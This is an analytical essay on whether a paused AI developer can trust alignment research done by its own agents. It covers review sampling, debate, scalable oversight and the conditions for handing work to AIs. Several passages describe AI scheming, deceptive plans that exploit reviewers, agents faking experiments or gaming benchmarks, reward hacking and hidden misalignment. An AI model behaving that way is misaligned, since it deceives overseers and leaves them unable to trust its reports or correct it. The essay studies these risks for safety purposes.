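Abram Demski, who finds the argument plausible, concludes in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that if slop is the main danger, reducing it helps both capability research and alignment research. This is awkward for a paused developer, because training its agents to reason more reliably about hard questions would make them more capable as well as safer to delegate to.

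### Capability research gets corrected from outside

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at false beliefs, because a model that predicts badly scores worse and training corrects it. Nothing comparable corrects a model whose goals match what people want in every training situation but differ elsewhere, because it looks exactly like an aligned model on the tests.

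Developers can measure a model's coding on a benchmark, but no benchmark covers its behaviour in situations it has never encountered. This is one reason why AI agents are likely to speed up capability research more than alignment research. A pause stops the developer from using agents to build a stronger model, but without such a benchmark, the developer still lacks a clear sign that it has done enough alignment research to resume.

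Carlsmith finds some comfort in how hard it is to evaluate parts of capability research and other sciences too. The difficulty will also slow capability research, and companies will work hard to solve it because so much valuable automation depends on a solution. A paused developer's rivals may therefore advance more slowly than it fears. But Carlsmith also notes that errors may do less harm in other fields, and that the automation of science in general may come too late to help. A developer that only has six months can't wait for another industry to solve the problem. The difference between alignment and capability research is therefore smaller than Yudkowsky suggests, but it remains an objection.

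### Whether an AI that could solve alignment could be trusted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan more completely. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that solving alignment requires a far deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. They argue that an AI able to supply that understanding would be smart enough to be dangerous and deceptive. They think researchers working on such a hard problem would be extremely unlikely to tell honest solutions from traps.

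Noticing a trap wouldn't be enough either. A developer that keeps rejecting flawed plans and asking for new ones may end up with a plan too complicated for it to see what is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same selection for approval, but here the AI may be exploiting it on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the field has not shown it can sort good plans from bad ones even when people write all the plans, nobody is trying to deceive anyone, and there are years to think.

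*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to the book, offers a way around this. Developers could build AIs of roughly human ability that they had good reason to trust, and have those AIs work on the remaining problems, rather than get a complete solution from a superhuman AI. If today's alignment researchers could succeed given several more decades, many trustworthy AIs of similar ability might do the same work much sooner.

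Whether this reply works depends on how hard alignment is. More human-level researchers might be enough if progress mostly requires a great deal of competent work, but not if it requires insights that no human-level researcher would ever have. No one knows which is true, so Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that delegation must fail. Their point about repeatedly rejecting plans holds even if they are wrong about the difficulty. When a developer rejects a hundred plans and accepts the next, its reviewers' failure to find a flaw is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound than it would be after one attempt.

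### Automation that needs a human safety argument

In *Automation collapse* (2024), Irving and co-authors had already questioned whether testing could solve this problem. If people could train models with the agents' alignment methods and see which models were safe, they wouldn't have to understand the methods.

They compare three arrangements:

- People design the overall safety method, and AIs fill in the details.
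- AIs invent the method, and people judge it by experiments they already know how to run.
- AIs invent the method, and people check the reasoning behind it as well as the results.

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents devised methods for repairing known faults, and these methods were scored on fixed benchmarks. This resembles the arrangement that judges methods only by familiar experiments. To trust the study's results for a dangerous model, a developer would need an argument that the agents, their environment and the tests would together catch any unsafe method. Irving and co-authors point out that this combination is itself a safety method designed by people, so it "collapses" into the arrangement in which people design the method and needs the same scrutiny. For example, someone has to ask whether people consistently misjudge some results in ways the agents could learn to exploit.

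Checking the agents' reasoning avoids the collapse, but it requires a lot of work from reviewers. Suppose an agent finds an ordinary-looking request that makes a model misbehave. The agent may have searched through a vast number of paraphrases for one that happened to work, and no real user might ever write it. The example would then be weak evidence of the model's intentions, but a reviewer would have to understand in detail how the agent produced it to find this out. Such errors make a model look more dangerous than it is, so unreliable research can also waste part of a pause on a false alarm.

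This is the easiest of the objections to act on. Irving and co-authors don't think the collapse is necessarily bad, since the automated version may still be much faster. They want developers to write down, before starting, why the whole process would catch an unsafe model, and to ask whether less automation would do. For instance, a developer could train one model to rewrite requests until another misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design any experiment it likes. A limited system like this is easier to analyse and may work with weaker models, so the developer could start sooner. The objection is compatible with automation, as long as developers don't use test scores as a substitute for a safety argument.

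### What the alternative would be

These criticisms do not apply to much useful work, because people can check it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) distinguishes automating processes that people have designed from automating research itself, including choosing ideas. Its author thought that developers could already automate many safety processes with direct benefits, but doubted that the AIs of the time could do the research. For example, a coding model that cheats less often is an improvement even if nobody can say what the result implies for a superintelligence. The critics' argument applies when someone tries to draw conclusions about a superintelligence from that result.

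The best defence of research that people can't easily check is that the alternative may be less research in the same time. A company doesn't get a longer pause by declining to use its agents. In the example of the ten papers, the research reduced the chance of scheming from 50% to about 9%, even with its doubtful assumption. Ten papers written by agents in a week could be more valuable than one written by people in six months.

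The harm comes from reading the result as 0.0017%. Suppose the developer would train the next model only if the chance of scheming were below 1%. A developer that allowed for the shared assumption would hold back, and the papers would make it safer. One that ignored the assumption would go ahead, and the same papers would make it more reckless. The argument about lost time therefore supports running the agents, but gives little reason to believe their assessment.

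Some developers may not be able to hold back. A company might reasonably accept a 9% risk if a less careful rival is a few weeks from overtaking it. But it would then have strong reason to use those weeks to test the shared assumption, ask its government for help or seek an agreement with the rival. A company that believed the risk was 0.0017% would see no need to do any of this.

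## Reviewing the output and deciding whether it can be relied on

A paused developer needs people to look for errors and shared assumptions in its agents' research, but it will have far fewer reviewers than agents. Suppose 100,000 agents each finish a report every ten days, for a total of 10,000 reports a day. If 300 people each read two reports a day, they cover 600, or 6%. If they take weekends off while the agents keep working, they cover only about 4%. Reading everything would take 5,000 people working every day, which is about half the number Epoch AI estimates all the frontier AI companies employ together.

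### What a random sample can show

Reviewers can still learn something about all the reports from a random sample. Let p be the share of reports that contain a flaw, and d the chance that a reviewer who reads a flawed report notices the flaw. The chance of catching at least one flawed report in a sample of n is

P = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

To reach a chosen value of P, reviewers therefore have to read

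n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p × d)

If 1% of reports are flawed, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes the following sample.

| How often reviewers notice the flaw | Reports to read | Time for 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 299 | Half a day |
| Half the time | 598 | One day |
| One time in ten | 2,995 | Five days |
| Never | No sample is large enough | – |

Sampling takes little effort and is effective at catching common carelessness, such as agents claiming to have run experiments they skipped. It is useless against flaws that reviewers never notice, however much they read, and these are the errors that most worry the critics.

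Catching one flawed report leaves the others in place. If agents produced 10,000 reports a day and 1% were flawed, there would be 100 flawed reports a day. Catching one is useful mainly because the developer then knows what to look for. If one agent left out a control experiment, a program can search every other agent's logs for the same omission.

If reviewers find no flaws in a sample of n reports, and they notice a flaw with probability d, then with 95% confidence the share of flawed reports is below about 3/(n × d). For example, if 600 reports look clean and reviewers notice half of all flaws, probably fewer than 1% of reports have flaws of the kinds reviewers can notice. That could still mean as many as 18,000 flawed reports over six months.

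Random sampling is also poor protection against a single critical error. If one of the day's 10,000 reports contains a mistake that would overturn the safety assessment, a sample of 600 includes it only 6% of the time, so reviewers who notice half of all flaws would catch it only 3% of the time. A developer should use random samples to estimate how common errors are, but have people read every report that its decision to train the next model depends on.

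All of these calculations need a value for d, which the developer can estimate by planting errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with the help of agents. If reviewers find 50 of 100 planted errors, d is probably between 0.4 and 0.6 for errors like those. Errors hidden by an agent may resemble real ones more closely than errors a person would invent. But the contest can't measure how often reviewers miss a kind of error that neither team has thought of.

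### Review methods, from cheap to expensive

Before a reviewer spends half a day on a report, an automated check should rerun the agent's code with a new random seed, on a machine the agent can't reach, and compare the results with those reported. This is the easiest check, and it catches invented numbers, missing files and lucky scores. It also removes most of the benefit of resubmitting a method in the hope of a better score, which was the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August study. It won't catch a badly designed experiment, which gives the same misleading answer every time.

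Testing the finding on new models and data takes more work, because someone has to supply data that the agents haven't already learned to exploit. It catches methods that work only where the agents developed them, such as the method that failed on coding in the April study on weak labels. It can't catch failures that appear only in models more capable than any the developer has. Each new dataset also becomes less useful once agents have seen how their methods score on it.

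For important results, the developer can have a different model answer the same question from scratch, without seeing the first agent's code or conclusion. The second model might use different data or a different measure, and so reveal a choice that the first agent didn't report. This check is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on a tenth of questions and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on one question in a hundred. If half of each model's errors come from a shared bias, both are wrong on at least one in twenty. A model from another developer would probably share fewer biases with the first, but sending it secret research would be a security risk. Running an openly available model on the developer's own chips avoids that risk, though the model may be less capable.

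Expert readers can judge what the easier checks don't test, including whether the experiment answers the question and whether the conclusion follows. The graders in the NeurIPS study rejected both papers for such faults. But two reports a day may be far too fast for the hardest work. Greenblatt warns in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that on some conceptual problems, people might need many months or even years to check work that would have taken them years to produce. Checking such work would take a reviewer longer than the whole pause.

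Agents can help experts review long research faster by organising it so that each claim rests on stated assumptions and on evidence a person can check separately. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes a reviewer asking whether the agents considered a certain objection, and an AI pointing the reviewer to the part of the record where they did. The reviewer can check many points this way without reading everything, but the method gives little protection against flaws the reviewer does not think to ask about.

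Structured debate uses the most resources per report because it requires two AIs as well as a person's time. One AI defends a claim, the other attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to check the whole report, because the attacker has an incentive to point out its weakest step.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate in an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to assess. The researchers designed the experiment so that judges would not already know the answers. Judges who had been less confident beforehand benefited more. Those who were highly confident afterwards were more reliable, so a developer could accept highly confident verdicts and send the rest to a second judge. However, ten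 discoveries are a small sample, and the researchers knew the answer to each. A disputed question in alignment may have no known answer, and the winning argument may only be the more persuasive one.

### Trusting agents where people can't check the work

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. The five methods above are mostly ways to judge the research. When they aren't enough, the developer also has to examine how it trained the agent and how the agent behaves on work that people can check. Most evaluation in ordinary life combines both kinds of judgment. A patient who can't check a diagnosis may still have good reason to trust a doctor with the right training and a good track record.

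The process has to include training agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. Human approval is too unreliable a reward for such tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. The developer can train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over (generalisation), or it can break a hard judgement into parts that people can judge (scalable oversight).

#### Relying on generalisation

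Suppose the developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The developer can't score the designs directly, but it can train the agent to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, which might help it design better experiments.

The agent learns only from the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly without learning anything about honesty. The developer also can't find out whether the skill has carried over unless it can judge the new experiments, and if it could do that, it would have less need for generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or use scalable oversight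 to judge at least some of the hard tasks and check whether the skill carried over.

They are less worried about the change from training to real use, because the developer can keep training an agent on the work it is doing. This seems too relaxed for a safety assessment, where the feedback may come too late.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from the April study, which showed that a model can learn to do better than its supervisor. But the agents chose their training methods using scores based on correct labels, which nobody would have for a hard-to-supervise task.

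Models' success at writing, another fuzzy task, does not strongly support some people's expectation that training on more and more checkable tasks will improve models at everything else. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly well, so models probably learned it from human feedback and not by generalising from mathematics and code. There is also evidence that bad habits carry over from training to real use. Greenblatt points out that recent models cheat in ways that resemble the reward hacking they may have learned in training.

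Greenblatt proposes deliberately worsening supervision to measure how well good behaviour carries over to tasks that are harder to supervise. A developer could train one model with graders who spend ten minutes on each answer, another with graders who spend an hour and a third with graders who spend a day, and then have experts examine all three models' work for a week. If the model trained by the hurried graders does nearly as well as the others, behaviour doesn't depend much on the quality of supervision, which is a reason to expect it to hold up on tasks that are somewhat too hard to supervise. If the quality of the work falls steeply with less grading time, that is a warning that it may not hold up. He doubts that the results would form a clean curve. The experiment also covers only work that experts can judge in a week, so the developer would still have to extrapolate to work that they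 can't.

#### Breaking judgements into parts

Scalable oversight methods are meant to make the output easier to judge. The simplest improvements don't involve AI. A developer can choose and train its reviewers carefully, require agents to mark the important decisions in their work, or use the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing the others'. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures not to be enough, because human judgement is limited however well the developer organises it. In more ambitious methods, AIs divide a large question into smaller ones, people answer those, and the AIs combine the answers.

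With only 300 reviewers, the developer would want AIs to judge most of the debates too. An AI can be the judge if it is weaker than the debaters but trustworthy, perhaps because it isn't capable enough to scheme. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate made weaker AI judges significantly more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

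*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It tests whether a weak judge assigns better rewards to a stronger model's answers after a debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing from a single AI adviser. This is closer to what a developer would do in training, where a judge has to score huge numbers of answers and some mistakes are tolerable. Mistakes matter more in a safety assessment. The two studies may not conflict, but a developer would have to test its own judges on the kind of question they would be judging before relying on them.

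The method also becomes weaker when a developer needs it more. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one, including debate and a search for hidden weaknesses in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but that overseers in all four games succeeded less often as the AI they oversaw became stronger. Carlsmith likewise finds it hard to imagine that AI help would let typical online crowd workers judge new research in string theory.

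The UK institute's paper identifies two further gaps. Some of the smaller questions still need judgement, such as, perhaps, how much an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted fault reveals about the next model. Experts could disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Dividing the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

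The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate suits a deductive argument, where the attacker only has to show that one step is false. A safety assessment combines many probabilities, which may depend on the same assumption. In the earlier example of ten papers, a judge could decide every debate about an individual paper correctly and still badly underestimate the risk of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this well. This gap is the more serious of the two for an assessment of the next model, because better judges wouldn't close it.

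### Tests of the agents' judgement

A developer can test its agents' judgement only on questions that somebody can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions. The first is tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, so that non-specialists can stand in for overwhelmed reviewers while specialists supply the answers. The second is research that people finished after the model's training data ends.

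In one proposed test, agents receive the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project up to a certain point and continue the work. The developer then compares their progress with what the human researchers did next. This tests choices that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as when to settle on an approach, which was a weak point for both agents in the NeurIPS study. A pause helps a little, because people keep finishing new projects that the unchanged model has never seen.

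Published research may not include enough of the conceptual work that matters most. Greenblatt suggests using unpublished research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which have both worked on such questions. Agents could try to reproduce or improve on this research, which would not have been in their training data. He warns that the best answer to an open question may differ from the one people reached. Agents trained to match human conclusions could therefore learn human mistakes, so this kind of test is better for measuring agents than for training them.

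Another test is whether agents can tell when pieces of evidence are correlated. Agents would estimate the chances of events that share causes, and the developer would score their estimates against what happened. Suppose each of ten flights from one airport has a 10% chance of delay. If the delays were independent, the chance that all ten would be late is one in ten billion. If the only likely cause is a storm that would delay them all, the chance is close to one in ten. An agent that often treats related events as independent shouldn't be used to combine papers into a safety assessment. An agent that avoids this mistake with flights might still make it in alignment research, where the common cause is harder to see.

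One proposal, which Bowkis and colleagues call "compactification", is to condense the research so that people can keep up with it. From time to time, an agent would write a few new papers meant to capture what a large collection had established. To score the new papers, the developer would give them to a second agent that hasn't seen the originals and measure how well it can predict the originals' conclusions. In the illustration above, agents write 300,000 reports in a month. If they condensed these into 50 papers, the developer could assign six reviewers to each paper for the whole next month.

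This would make careful reading possible again and leave fewer results to combine. But the score rewards agreement with the original collection, even where the collection is wrong. If all 300,000 reports relied on the same false assumption, 50 papers that relied on it too could score perfectly. The developer would still have to look for that assumption, although six people with a month for one paper are much more likely to find it than one person with half a day.

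People need time to design and interpret most of these tests, and they will have little to spare during the pause. Greenblatt expects this kind of testing to be "a huge mess" if a developer has to do all of it in a few months. The developer could start much of it before the pause, on weaker models, and lose little of its lead.

### The decision at the end of the pause

When its lead is nearly gone, a developer can rely only on results that people have checked, extend the pause, or hand the research over to its AIs.

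Using only checked results is safe, but a developer that followed this rule strictly would in effect be extending the pause. It could repair known faults in its current model, improve its monitoring and publish what it had learned, but it couldn't justify training a much more capable model. That would take an overall safety assessment, which no one can check the way they can check a cheating rate.

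A developer also has options between supervising every result and handing everything over. Carlsmith points out that AIs could do alignment research as well as the best human experts while people continued to evaluate it, stepping in only when they saw a problem. Greenblatt describes partial deference, in which a developer trusts the AIs on some tasks and keeps others, such as decisions about strategy, for people. A company whose agents had passed tests on experimental work but failed those on combining evidence could reasonably choose partial deference. It would then move only as fast as its people could make the remaining decisions.

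#### Conditions for passing the buck

Clymer calls it "passing the buck" when AIs do most of a company's AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. A company can reach this point without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and a person still has to press "approve", the approval is only a formality. The developer in the illustration, whose agents finish 10,000 reports a day, would already be close to this point for the reports that nobody reads.

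He gives two conditions under which handing over a task is safer than keeping people in charge of it:

- **Capability.** The AIs are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task.
- **Trust.** The AIs are about as safe as they appear in tests, and will probably stay at least as safe as the people they replace until the task is finished.

Clymer expects the capability condition to be fairly easy to check. Researchers would work with the AIs for several months and see whose judgement proved better. They could also leave a year of safety research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovered the results. A trial of several months would take up the whole pause for many developers, so it would have to begin when the pause did, with a model that didn't change much afterwards.

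He offers several arguments for the trust condition, and a developer could combine them. The developer might show that the AIs aren't faking good behaviour and will work to keep one another aligned, or that automatic safeguards would hold even if the AIs were misaligned. It might give the AIs incentives to behave, such as payment for exposing misconduct by other AIs. Or closely supervised AIs might already have studied the question so thoroughly that more supervised research would be unlikely to change the answer.

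The argument that AIs will keep one another aligned depends on them failing in different ways. Clymer himself gives the example of a persuasive idea that spreads through a population of identical copies and changes what they all value. Human overseers might have noticed and stopped it. By default, the plan would produce a workforce of copies of one model, which is badly suited to keeping itself aligned in this way.

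Clymer's standard is also relative. He compares the AIs with human overseers, who make mistakes and may leak secrets, and doesn't claim that the result would be safe in absolute terms. Passing the standard shows that AIs would manage the next step better than people would, but it doesn't show that anyone should take that step.

#### Greenblatt's conditions for deferring

Greenblatt has a more ambitious handover in mind, in which AIs develop their own successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. This is the handoff that ends the pause in the Plan C roadmap. He thinks it could go well if the AIs met roughly the following conditions:

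- They aren't scheming, and nothing else makes their tests misleading, such as poisoned training data or an awareness of being tested.
- They match the best human experts in safety research and strategy, including on questions where nobody will ever give them feedback.
- They accept correction and shutdown by the people officially in charge.
- They stay this way through work that would take people years or decades.

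The AIs don't have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes that good enough AIs would make each generation better aligned and wiser than the last, and he calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "basin of good deference". He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but nobody knows how good the first AIs have to be. He favours handing over to the weakest models that can do the job, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to supervise.

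A developer could rehearse the handover on a smaller scale. If the AIs were going to work alone for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. Greenblatt therefore doesn't think the length of the task is the main difficulty. But people would still have to judge those four years of work at the end of the trial.

#### Whether a few months are enough

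Greenblatt tentatively estimates that AIs that start in good condition have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month of lead over competitors. The estimate assumes the AIs are already in good condition, which is what the pause is meant to achieve, so it isn't a reason for optimism about a short pause. He also considers a rushed handover hugely risky.

Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AIs. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he says it is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in a year. He thinks a decade would probably be too short with only human researchers, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

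He gives several reasons. A capable but misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on quick feedback to reveal the worst failures. The way AI works may change several times on the way to superintelligence, and a developer might have to stop more than once and repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures may also add time, for example if a safer method needs a longer training run. He adds that deep problems have never been solved so quickly.

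The appeal to history is the weakest of these reasons for doubt, because no earlier field had millions of AI researchers. At 100 times human speed, each would do 25 years of thinking in three months. But the need to repeat training runs is a strong reason, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a run much. Repeating a three-month run even once would take half of a six-month pause.

Kokotajlo's Plan A avoids the deadline because its international agreement lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Even so, he thinks overall that the world will not solve it in time. A company pausing alone has to decide before a rival overtakes it, however much its reviewers have checked. Greenblatt thinks such a company should hand over only if that looked better than every alternative, and he warns that when time is running out, even a handover that meets this standard could be extremely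 risky.
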